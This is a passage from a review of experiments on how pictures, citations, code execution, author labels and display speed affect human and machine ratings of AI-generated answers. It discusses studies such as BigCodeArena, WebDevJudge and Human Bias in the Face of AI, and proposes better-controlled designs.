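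The first experiment used 136 photographs from the broadcaster Voice of America, each with one caption by a journalist and one by GPT-4V. Some participants chose the caption they would publish, and others tried to identify the AI caption. Within each task, one group saw the photograph and captions, while the other also saw the news article. GPT-4V saw the article only when the participants did.

| Information given to raters and GPT-4V | Chose the AI caption to publish | Correctly identified the AI caption |
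|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 53% (96 raters) | 71% (93 raters) |
| Photograph and article | 61% (87 raters) | 49% (100 raters) |

Every rater saw the photograph, so these results can't show what difference it made. They don't isolate the effect of the article either, because it changed both what the raters knew and what GPT-4V wrote. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning* by Jiang, Dale and Lu, gives slightly different numbers of raters. It reports a t-statistic of 3.16 for the rise in preference, which corresponds to about 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 in a pilot of 80 people.

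In the second experiment, every rater saw both the photograph and the full article, and only the AI caption varied. GPT-4o wrote 111 captions from the full article, 111 from the opening sentence and the sentences around the photograph, and 111 from an excerpt of an unrelated article. Ninety-six people chose captions to publish, and another 96 tried to identify the AI captions.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Chose the AI caption to publish | Correctly identified the AI caption |
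|---|---|---|
| Full article | 60% | 51% |
| Sentences near the photograph | 64% | 50% |
| Excerpt from another article | 33% | 58% |

Raters noticed many of the mismatched captions, though they may have used the article rather than the photograph to do so. They still chose a third of the captions written from the wrong story, even with the right story and the photograph in front of them, so showing people evidence doesn't ensure that they use it.

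The argument about writing style is based on a regression in which Jiang tested which features of the captions in the first experiment predicted raters' choices when GPT-4V had written from the article. Match with the photograph is measured by CLIPScore, which uses an image-matching model to score how closely a caption corresponds to a picture. The table converts Jiang's odds ratios to the change in odds when a feature is one standard deviation higher.

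| Feature | Preferring the AI caption | Identifying it as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | +49% | −10% |
| Match with the photograph | +18% | −2% (not significant) |
| Share of the article's names included | +10% | +2% (not significant) |
| Proportion of proper nouns | +6% | −14% |
| Past-tense language | −11% | +13% |
| Pronouns | −6% | +4% (not significant) |

Raters preferred captions that matched the photograph better, as Jiang's argument predicts. But length had a much stronger association with preference, and the match had almost no association with identifying AI captions. Even with the photograph in view, raters relied on misleading features of style, such as the past tense, which they treated as a sign of AI although the journalists had used it more.

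The exact figures may be unreliable because the preference analysis includes 13,056 judgments, but the 87 raters who saw the article could have made only 11,832.

How well a caption matches the picture is also a poor substitute for human preference. Jiang and colleagues calculated that choosing the caption with the higher CLIPScore would favor the AI version 36% of the time without the article and 26% with it, whereas people's preference for the AI captions rose with the article. A good news caption often names people and events that nobody could identify from the photograph alone.

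The claim is plausible but unproven. To test it directly, researchers would need to show the same captions to a group without the photographs and repeat the regression. Tense and pronouns should predict that group's choices more strongly if seeing the photograph reduces reliance on style.

### Choosing a picture for an article

In another chapter of the dissertation, Jiang kept the article the same and varied the picture. News photographs are often only loosely related to the story, as when a report on trade policy appears with a picture of a port. Jiang uses the term "visual narrative freedom" for the range of plausible pictures a generator can produce from one text.

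The human experiment used 108 short news articles. For each one, the image generator Imagen 3 made a picture from a detailed description of the original photograph, from its caption, or from the whole article. Ninety-eight raters read each article and chose between the original photograph and one of the generated pictures. No rater saw the same article twice.

| Text given to the generator | Chose the generated picture |
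|---|---|
| Description of the original photograph | 44.0% |
| Caption | 43.6% |
| Whole article | 53.1% |

The first two figures were significantly below 50% and the third was significantly above it. Jiang concludes that looser text gives the generator more freedom to produce pictures that people prefer to the ones journalists chose.

Jiang's own measurements weaken this explanation, because pictures made from captions differed more from the originals than pictures made from descriptions did. If freedom alone made pictures more popular, the captions should have produced a gain too, but they didn't. With the whole article, the generator had more freedom, but it also had the text that raters would judge the picture against. A better test of freedom would compare pictures made from a short, vague summary of the article with pictures made from the full text.

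A picture's fit with the article seems to matter. In a separate test, people rated how well the original photographs suited the articles, and their ratings correlated at 0.66 with a CLIPScore. Generated pictures with a CLIPScore one standard deviation higher had about 85% higher odds of winning. When the generator had received the whole article, the generated picture's odds were about 31% lower if the original photograph fitted one standard deviation better. Jiang didn't deliberately vary the fit, so these are correlations.

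The appearance of generated pictures counts against them. Jiang repeated the description test with three other generators, 97 new raters and newer descriptions. The generated picture won 28.6% of the time with Imagen 4, 17.9% with GPT-Image-1 and 18.0% with Qwen-Image. All three fell short of 50% by much more than the 9 points Imagen 3 gained from being given the article, so giving other generators the article may not be enough for them to beat the originals.

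Raters in this study were choosing a picture to publish, not deciding what to believe. Unlike a photograph, which can be evidence that an event happened, a picture generated from an article can only repeat or embellish what the article says. Similarly, if a chatbot writes faulty instructions for a bicycle chain and then draws a diagram from them, the diagram will match the instructions, and a rater who treats the match as confirmation will be wrong.

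### Rating a picture against its text version

A picture can also replace the text entirely. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *FVH-Bench*, a safety test for image generators. For each of 100 requests for harmful material, such as fabricated records, they paired a generated image with a plain-text version of the request's content. Five trained raters scored how well each version served the intended purpose, from 1 to 5.

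Each rater saw only one version of a pair in the first session and the other a week later. The analysis uses the difference between the two scores from the same rater:

Δ = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1/Rᵢ) × Σⱼ (y_ij,image − y_ij,text)

Here y_ij is rater *j*'s score for pair *i*, Rᵢ is the number of raters who scored both versions, and *n* is the number of pairs. If a strict rater gives the text 2 and the image 3, while a generous one gives them 4 and 5, both differences are 1, so the raters' general severity cancels out. Zhu and colleagues point out that the study's 1,000 scores are not 1,000 independent observations, because they come from five people and 100 pairs.

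The two versions come from the same request but may differ in content. An image generator may garble a sentence or add a convincing detail that the text version lacks, and the paired difference includes the effect of such changes. The week's gap makes evaluators less likely to compare the versions directly, but they may still remember the first one. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a higher rating doesn't show that an image would deceive more people or cause more harm in the real world.

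### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how human raters judge text-and-picture AI answers after the pictures are removed. Suitable answers already exist in datasets such as *InterMT* (2025), which collects human preferences about conversations that combine text and images.

The experiment needs four views of each pair of answers: text only, pictures only, text with the original pictures, and text with irrelevant pictures. Comparing text with the original pictures against text only measures the total effect of the pictures, and comparing it against pictures only measures the effect of adding the text. The irrelevant pictures serve the same purpose as the plain photograph of a rope in the bowline example, and the first three views allow the same test of whether the channels' effects are additive.

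Irrelevant pictures should show the right subject without helping with the task. The photographs in Newman and colleagues' experiments showed the subject of the claim but gave no evidence about it. For instructions about a bicycle chain, a photograph of a bicycle would work, but a photograph of a cake would look like a mistake and might lose the answer votes. Researchers should add irrelevant pictures to one answer at a time, because any benefit may cancel out if both answers have one.

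Half of the pairs should contain one answer with a known error in the text. Raters would say which answer they would rather receive and which text is more accurate. If the original pictures help them find the error but the irrelevant ones don't, raters are using the pictures as evidence. If either kind makes a faulty answer seem more accurate, the pictures are leading raters to overrate the text. If the original pictures change which answer raters want but not which text they judge more accurate, raters value the pictures themselves.

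By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% between any two views would take about 6,240 independent judgments across all four views. Machine judges would be cheaper than people, but their agreement with people can be misleading. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that language models matched human ratings of overall image quality but differed on individual attributes. The models judged composition well but were much worse at noticing incorrect anatomy. A machine judge with similar weaknesses could agree with people about which answer is better while missing an error that the picture should have helped it find.

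## Citations, test runs and other means of checking

Some additions to an answer exist mainly to help raters check it, such as a link to a source, a program that runs, or a second AI's verdict on the facts. An accurate diagram can also help a rater spot a mistake in the text beside it, but it usually has other uses too. Checking aids can improve a rater's judgment only if the rater uses them, but their presence alone can make an answer more persuasive.

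Suppose a chatbot says that cooked rice keeps for four days in the fridge and links to a food agency's website. One rater opens the link, finds that the agency recommends one day, and marks the answer down. Another doesn't open it but gives the answer credit for having a source. Removing the link would change the two judgments in opposite directions, so the average change could be close to zero. Researchers therefore need to record who used the channel. They also need a version that looks the same but is useless for checking, such as a link to an unrelated page, which serves the same purpose as the irrelevant picture in the previous experiments.

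### Random citations and trust

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five linked citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. The researchers recorded whether people checked the citations and asked how much they trusted each answer.

People trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. A random citation doesn't support the answer, so it can increase trust only by its appearance. In the signal detection terms used for pictures, an unopened citation can make raters more willing to accept any answer, but it can't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

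People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This result is harder to interpret because people chose whether to check. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by requiring a random half of participants to open a link before rating. If the content of the page matters, opening a random citation should lower trust much more than opening a relevant one. If trust fell equally in both cases, the instruction to check would probably be making people suspicious.

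### Votes on answers with sources

The experiment measured trust in single answers, but voting platforms record which of two answers people choose. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers by models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims they were cited for. Longer searches or better answers could explain part of this correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment on random citations.

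*OmniScientist* (2025) reports a similar pattern from ScienceArena, a platform where PhD students and academics vote on AI systems' research work. In literature reviews, responses with more citations consistently did better, even when they barely discussed the works they cited. Responses that discussed a few important works in depth often lost. The paper calls this a visual bias, but it gives no vote counts or effect sizes. "Bias" may be too strong a word, since a literature review is supposed to cover the literature and one of the responses the paper criticises had only five citations.

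In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) separated the number of citations from the variety of sources. They analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons between 23 models, judged by 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied 169 comparisons between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level expertise. Both groups could consult the cited sources.

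The measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. If an answer has eight citations to eight different sources, H is 3. If it splits them equally between two sources, H is 1, and if all eight go to one source, H is 0.

Hou and colleagues used a mixed model that also adjusted for answer length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

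| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | not significant |

The negative figures for the number of citations are better evidence that raters dislike repetition than that they dislike sources. The model holds the variety of sources constant, so extra citations are mostly repeats, and naming the same paper after every sentence clutters an answer without supporting it better. Citing a new paper usually increases both the number and the variety, so its overall effect could be positive or negative. The figures therefore don't necessarily contradict the results from the other two platforms.

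The ResearchQA figures are larger but less reliable, partly because there are so few comparisons. The SciArena analysis also includes terms for the models that wrote the answers, so it can allow for one model being better than another, while the ResearchQA analysis has no such term. If one of ResearchQA's two models wrote better answers and also cited more varied sources, the regression could attribute the effect of that model's other strengths to its sources.

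A mismatch occurs when the text cites a reference that is missing from the list, or the list includes one that the text never cites. Raters seem to penalise mismatches, which suggests that at least some of them looked at the citations carefully, but they could find a mismatch without opening a link. The analysis doesn't measure whether raters opened the sources or whether the sources supported the answers, so it describes preferences about the appearance of citations more than their accuracy.

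### Damaging the reference list

Hou and colleagues also made counterfactual edits, but tested them only on machine judges. They took the ResearchQA answers and changed one answer's reference list but not its text. Four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork) then judged the pairs without being able to look anything up.

Changing the publication years to future years or wrong past years, or shuffling the words in the titles, reduced the preference for the edited answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges.

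The swapped links would be a serious fault for a person who follows them, because they lead to the wrong papers, but judges that can't open links could hardly detect the swap. These judges were responding to how the references looked, perhaps helped by what they remembered about the papers. Their reactions weren't always sensible. Wrong past years hurt an answer more than future years did, even though a paper can't come from the future. The random past dates may have made the sources look old.

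Swapped links would be a very useful test for human raters because they keep the citations' appearance but remove most of their value for checking. A researcher could show people the same pair of answers with correct links, swapped links or no citations. Comparing swapped links with no citations would measure how much the citations' appearance persuades raters. The difference between correct and swapped links would measure the effect of using the links, which should be close to zero among people who never click.

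### Letting voters run the code

Code is hard to judge by reading. Two programs for a photo gallery can both look reasonable, yet only one may display the photos properly. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of Chatbot Arena that runs the programs for its visitors.

A visitor describes a program, two hidden models each write it, and the platform runs both versions in isolated environments. The visitor sees the results next to the code and can click buttons, play a game, read error messages, or edit the code and run it again. Neither result appears until both programs have finished, so the visitor can't favour a model for being faster. The visitor then votes with the same options as in Chatbot Arena.

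The platform collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses over five months from February 2025. They covered 10 models and 10 programming languages. Most participants were unpaid visitors, but 15 volunteers with programming experience also contributed under detailed guidelines. After removing conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which nobody ran the code, the researchers had 4,731 votes.

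Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which visitors used interactive programs, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In React, the most common environment for web pages, the average session had 12 key presses and six clicks. That is enough to notice a blank page or a broken button, but probably not to discover that a budgeting tool loses its data overnight. A vote after a short test may therefore still depend heavily on first impressions.

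In one conversation the researchers describe, a visitor asked for an event planner and tested it by entering a date, a time and a video link. The visitor then called the design boring, asked for emojis and brighter colours, and created a more detailed event in the new version. The first test mainly checked whether the program worked, and the second also checked whether it was pleasant to use. Running a program reveals both, so the vote alone can't show which mattered.

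To check the votes, two experienced programmers ran the code and rejudged 470 of the comparisons. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). Zhuo and colleagues argue that running the code makes human judgments more reliable. It probably does, but all the voters and both programmers had run the code, so there was no comparison group that judged the same programs from the code alone.

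### Execution results and screenshots for machine judges

Zhuo and colleagues compared judgments with and without execution results, but only with machine judges. They gave 15 models the visitors' requests and the two final programs, and asked them to predict the human vote as A, B or a tie. "Both bad" votes counted as ties. The judges saw only the code in one condition, and also saw the programs' output, error messages and screenshots in the other.

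| Machine judge | Code only | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with voters more often when they saw the results, and the median change across all 15 was a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The two InternVL3 models agreed with voters much less often, so some judges can't make good use of the extra information.

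Among the 13 judges that improved, the average gain was 13.7 points for diagrams, 6.8 for problem solving, 5.4 for games and 3.4 for web pages. The large gain for diagrams makes sense, since it is hard to picture a diagram from its code. However, diagrams made up only 3.1% of the prompts, so that figure is less certain. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains for problem solving as smaller than those for games, but their results show the opposite.

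The instructions changed along with the information judges saw, so this comparison isn't quite a channel ablation. Judges who saw only code had to focus on its quality, structure and theoretical correctness, while those who saw the results also had to consider the output and appearance. Some of the improvement may come from asking the second group to judge what visitors were judging. A cleaner test would give both groups the second set of instructions and tell the first group that the results were unavailable.

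The percentages also measure agreement with voters, who had seen the programs run. If an attractive page with a hidden fault won the vote, a judge that chose it would count as correct. Execution results can therefore bring a machine judge closer to human preferences without making it better at identifying which program works.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WEBDEVJUDGE*, separated the code from the picture of the finished page. They used 654 pairs of web pages from an earlier voting platform, but replaced the original votes with expert judgments. For each request, the experts had a checklist of features the page should have. The table shows how often machine judges agreed with the experts on the winner or on a tie.

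| Machine judge | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Adding code to the screenshots improved agreement by 3.7 to 10.7 points, while adding screenshots to the code improved it by 0.3 to 2.6 points. With 654 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so most of the gains from screenshots are too small to be sure of. When the judges scored one page at a time, three of the five did slightly better with code alone than with both. None of the judges came close to the 84.6% agreement that Li and colleagues report for people.

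Seeing a program run may still be important despite these small gains. Before choosing the pairs, the researchers discarded pages that failed to run, came up blank or displayed obvious errors, which are the cases where a screenshot would help most. A single screenshot also can't show what happens when someone presses a button, which visitors to BigCodeArena could do themselves.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of checking with an AI agent that clicked through the pages. On 502 questions about whether a particular feature worked, the agent was right 75.1% of the time, the same as GPT-4.1 reading the code, though they made different mistakes. When the agent reported that a feature worked, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4.1, which often assumed that a feature worked because it saw code for it. But the agent recognised only 70.3% of the working features, compared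 with 90.0% for GPT-4.1, because it sometimes failed to operate the page and concluded that the feature was broken. Combining the agent's tests with a code reader's judgments improved agreement on the main comparisons by just over one point.

### More close contests in code

Lee found more close contests in BigCodeArena than in Chatbot Arena, although one might expect fewer if running programs reveals differences that people can't see in the code. The winner received no more than 60% of the decisive votes in 41% of BigCodeArena comparisons, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena (the six of 34 pairs mentioned earlier). "Close" here describes the overall result and doesn't refer to votes for a tie.

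The difference can't show that running code makes people less decisive, because much more than the means of checking differs between the platforms:

- BigCodeArena compared 10 leading models from about the same time, so many of them may have been similarly good. The Chatbot Arena pairs were often badly matched, and the median winner received about 82% of the votes.
- Lee notes that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, so the 200-vote minimum for Chatbot Arena pairs would make near ties look rarer.
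- Ten models form 45 pairs, so BigCodeArena's 4,731 votes average only 105 per pair, even before removing ties. With 100 votes, a model that truly wins 65% of the time has about a 17% chance of appearing to be in a near tie. Chance can also make a truly close contest look one-sided.
- People asked for programs on one platform and mostly for written answers on the other, and they may also have had different levels of expertise.

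Running the programs could widen the margin by showing that one of them crashes, or narrow it by showing that two programs that look very different in code work equally well. An arena could measure the effect by randomly hiding the run button from half its visitors while showing both halves the same pairs of programs, though detecting a small change in the margin would take thousands of votes.

The experiment should also account for people who have the run button but don't press it. Comparing everyone who has the button with everyone who doesn't measures the effect of offering the channel. Comparing people who press it with people who don't is less reliable, because those who press it may be more careful or may have found the code harder to judge.

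### Accuracy as an outside criterion

A factual claim can be false and a program can fail a test, so researchers can study whether a means of checking, such as a citation or a test run, improves people's judgments as well as whether it changes them. They can't measure improvement in preferences for a warm voice or a neat layout, because nobody can mark those preferences right or wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) varied what an AI assistant showed people who were checking factual claims in AI-written text. One form of assistance showed only search results and evidence, while others added the assistant's verdict, explanation or confidence. The assistance made people more accurate overall, but they followed the assistant too readily when it was wrong if they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results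 and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Accuracy alone can hide this difference. The table uses invented figures for people judging whether claims are true. It assumes that how likely people are to agree with the assistant depends only on whether the assistant is right.

| What people see | Agree when the assistant is right | Agree when it is wrong | Accuracy if it is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
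|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 75% | 40% | 72% | 69% |
| Claim and evidence | 84% | 35% | 80% | 76% |
| Claim, evidence and verdict | 94% | 75% | 80% | 66% |

In the first row, people can't see the verdict, so "agree" means that they happen to reach the same conclusion. The calculation for the other rows is the same:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Here *q* is how often the assistant is right, *a* is how often people agree with it when it is right, and *b* is how often they agree when it is wrong. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, people are 80% accurate whether they see the evidence alone or the evidence with a verdict. But people who see the verdict accept three quarters of the assistant's mistakes, so their accuracy drops sharply on harder claims, much more than it does for people who see only the evidence.

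Seeing the assistant's verdict can help people. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, people who saw its verdict would be about 91% accurate, compared with 83% for those who saw only the evidence, so following it would usually be sensible. But people can't easily tell when the assistant's accuracy has fallen, and a confident explanation may discourage them from looking at the evidence that would reveal it. Experiments therefore need to report people's accuracy separately for the assistant's correct and incorrect verdicts.

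Jain and colleagues also found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence, without showing that confidence to people, was more accurate than relying on either alone. Such a system can accept the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and send the rest to a person. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do relatively well on the claims where its confidence is low.

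Machine judges can also become more accurate when they have a means of checking. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to decide whether AI agents had completed 155 tasks, such as finding information online, changing a database or editing a spreadsheet. Some judges saw only a record of the agent's actions, while others could search the web or inspect the finished database or document. The criterion was whether the task had succeeded, not which result people preferred.

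Judges with these tools had an average F1 score of 0.72, about 0.13 higher than those without them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of successful results that the judge accepts with the share of accepted results that are successful. The agent that clicked through web pages had weaker results, perhaps because querying a database is easier than operating an unfamiliar page. But Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools, and even these still made many errors.

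An outside criterion also depends on the accuracy of its labels. For the database and office tasks, programs checked the results and people then corrected mistakes. For some of the web searches, the "correct" label was the majority verdict of six AI models. A judge could score well on those searches by sharing the models' mistakes, so the results there are weaker evidence that tools improve accuracy.

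## Source labels, shown reasoning and other information around the answer

Raters can use a link or a test run to find faults in an answer. The author's name and the speed at which the words appear on the screen don't help them do that, but can still affect what they believe about the answer. Hiding this information doesn't always remove those beliefs, because a rater who doesn't know who wrote an answer may guess.

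### Correct and swapped author labels

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked people to choose between human writing and text by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. The writing tasks were to reword the start of a Wikipedia article, summarise a news story and argue for a position on a controversial topic. Each task had 600 pairs, and three raters judged each pair in each of three conditions. Raters saw only the numbers 1 and 2 above the texts in the first condition, correct "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels in the second, and the same labels swapped in the third. Each condition of a task had different raters. The table shows how often raters chose the text that a person had really written.

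| Task | No label | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Swapping the labels lowered the human text's share by 32 to 37 percentage points. The rewording result is especially surprising because raters only had to say which paragraph was more readable, which doesn't depend on who wrote it.

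The swap also makes it possible to separate the label from the writing. If the human text has an advantage *q* from its wording and the "Human Generated" label adds *L*, the log-odds of choosing the human text are:

correct labels: q + L

swapped labels: q − L

Half the difference between the two gives an *L* of 0.69 for rewording, 0.81 for summaries and 0.67 for persuasion. If two texts were equally good, the one labeled "Human Generated" would therefore win 66% to 69% of the time, a lead of about 115 to 140 Elo points.

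Half the sum gives *q*, which predicts how often the human text wins without labels. The predictions are 48% for rewording, 41% for summaries and 47% for persuasion. Those for rewording and persuasion are close to the observed figures, but the one for summaries is 4 points too low.

The gap may arise because raters in the no-label condition had to guess which text a person had written before choosing the one they preferred. They guessed correctly about half the time for rewording and persuasion, but 56.9% of the time for summaries. If they then treated their guess as a label, the human summary should win 0.569 × 60.8% + 0.431 × 23.5% = 44.7% of the time, close to the observed 45.0%. One close match doesn't prove that this happened. Asking for the guess after the preference would be a better control.

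Zhu and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart, but 56.9% of the 1,800 guesses about summaries were correct, which is too far above half to attribute to chance. The AI summaries were longer on average (44 words against 36), which may have helped people identify them.

The researchers warn that this bias could distort RLHF. The risk is greatest when raters compare human-written answers with AI answers and can guess which is which. When both answers come from AI systems, the relevant label is the name of the model or company, which this experiment didn't test.

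### Disclosure after a first rating

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read a text and rate its author. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text and asked the same questions again. Each person did this for four of 18 texts, which included an apology letter, a news report and a passage from a novel.

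GPT-4o wrote every text, with minor human corrections. The announced share of AI writing ranged from 0% to 100%, and the screen highlighted random sentences as AI-written. The researchers could therefore vary the apparent amount of AI writing without changing the texts.

The larger the announced share, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Readers also became less interested in future contact with the author. Trust, caring and likability fell more for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions, while competence fell less. Nakano and colleagues call the competence result a boost, but their coefficient is relative to factual descriptions, and adding it to the model's baseline still implies an average fall. People who rated their own AI skills more highly reacted less negatively.

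Some readers saw differences between the "human" and "AI" sentences that had no basis in how the researchers made the text. One thought the sentences had become shorter after the AI's editing, and another thought a story would have felt shallow without the AI's additions. Beliefs about authorship can evidently change what people notice in a text as well as the credit they give its author.

Having the same readers rate before and after disclosure avoids the differences in taste that can arise when labels are shown to separate groups, but the first rating can influence the second. Readers may stay close to their first rating, which would make the effect of disclosure look smaller, or take the repeated questions as a hint that their opinion ought to change, which would make it look larger. Some may also feel deceived, unlike people who knew about the AI from the start. Researchers can't reverse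 the order to balance out these effects.

The 0% condition helps control for the effect of rating twice, because those readers also rated each author twice. But learning that a text contains no AI writing also gives readers new information, and some thought better of the author for it. Suppose trust falls by 2 points after an announcement of 60% and rises by 1 point after an announcement of 0%. The 3-point gap measures the difference between the two announcements, but not how either compares with no announcement. Measuring that would require a third group that rates the author twice with no announcement in between. A fourth group could learn about the AI before reading, to test whether the surprise matters.

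These readers judged the author, not the text. Someone can think less of a friend for using a chatbot to apologise and still find the apology well written. So how far these ratings fell can't predict how often a reader would choose a different text.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters who know that their choices will train a system may also consider its abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that will copy the route imperfectly should take the longer road. Two raters who watch the same clips and want the same outcome can therefore disagree because they have different expectations of how well the car will drive after training.

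The paper includes this belief in the score that the Bradley-Terry formula uses:

score of a clip = α × Σₜ γᵗ × A_belief(sₜ, aₜ)

For each moment *t* in the clip, A_belief measures how much better the car's action *a* in situation *s* is than what the rater would expect the car to do. This comparison includes the likely consequences of the action, assuming the car then drives as the rater expects. The factor γ gives less weight to later moments, and α controls how consistently raters choose the clip with the higher score. The same action near a cliff can score well if the rater expects skilled driving afterwards and badly if not.

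To test whether beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that a random member of the crash group would be more cautious than a random member of the safe-drive group about two thirds of the time, counting ties as half. But neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the safe drive). The experiment therefore shows that the two videos had different effects, but not that either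 one changed preferences compared with seeing no video.

The result also depends on heavy filtering. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. A video of a crash could change how confident people feel, so this rule may have selected different kinds of answers in each group.

The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. The researchers asked which skills the car should learn, and the crash group's replies suggested more concern about its safety. That supports their explanation, but people who have just watched a crash would naturally mention it. A stronger test would be to show some raters the same crash but tell them it involved a different car with different software. If they became just as cautious, beliefs about the car in training could not be the reason.

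In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues tested whether accurate beliefs produce better training data. A program supplied the preferences, and the trained agent took random actions at one of four rates. In three of the four cases, training worked best when the program assumed the correct rate. When the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, assuming perfect behaviour worked better.

They recommend showing raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour. The examples need to include failures in proportion to how often they happen, because otherwise a developer could steer the preferences by choosing flattering clips.

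### How fast the words appear

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model generates it, so a faster model also looks different to the rater. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested how the display affects ratings, using fixed passages GPT-4 had written in advance. Their 297 participants imagined that they were writing a story or a business document and pressed a button to have AI continue it. Each person saw ten continuations, two in each of five display styles, and rated each one after all its text had appeared.

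| Style | Words per minute | Order | Time for 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | Normal | 38 seconds |
| Medium | 600 | Normal | 10 seconds |
| Fast | 6,000 | Normal | 1 second |
| Backwards | 600 | Last character first | 10 seconds |
| Random | 600 | Characters in random order | 10 seconds |

The medium, backwards and random styles took the same time, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. Comparing the first three styles isolates the effect of pace, which includes any effect of the different waiting times.

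Participants found the medium style most comfortable to read, followed by fast and slow, with backwards and random last. Many said they read along as the text appeared. Style accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort (partial η² = .19).

Quality ratings followed the same order, although the researchers had predicted no difference. They had paired passages with styles at random, so better writing in the medium style can't explain the result. The effect was much smaller than for comfort, accounting for about 2% of the variation, but it could still matter in a close comparison between two models that generate text at different speeds.

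Text that appeared at slow or medium speed seemed the most human-like, and text that appeared backwards or in random order seemed less trustworthy. Some participants also attributed qualities of the display style to the content. One said that the slow version "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power", and others found the random version more creative.

Zhou and colleagues collected ratings of single passages, so the experiment doesn't show how often pace would change a choice between two passages. A platform can avoid the problem by showing both answers only once they are complete, as BigCodeArena does with its programs.

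### Displayed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a chat program can display or hide it. Raters might use the reasoning to find a mistake, or they might take a long display as a sign of care without reading it. As with pictures, an experiment could separate these effects by showing correct and incorrect answers, each with its own reasoning, with reasoning of similar length from an unrelated question, and with no reasoning.

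In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fact-checkers accepted mistakes when an AI assistant explained its verdict, which gives some reason for concern. But an explanation written for a reader can be very different from the reasoning a model produces while reaching an answer, and the experiments showed the fact-checkers several kinds of information together.

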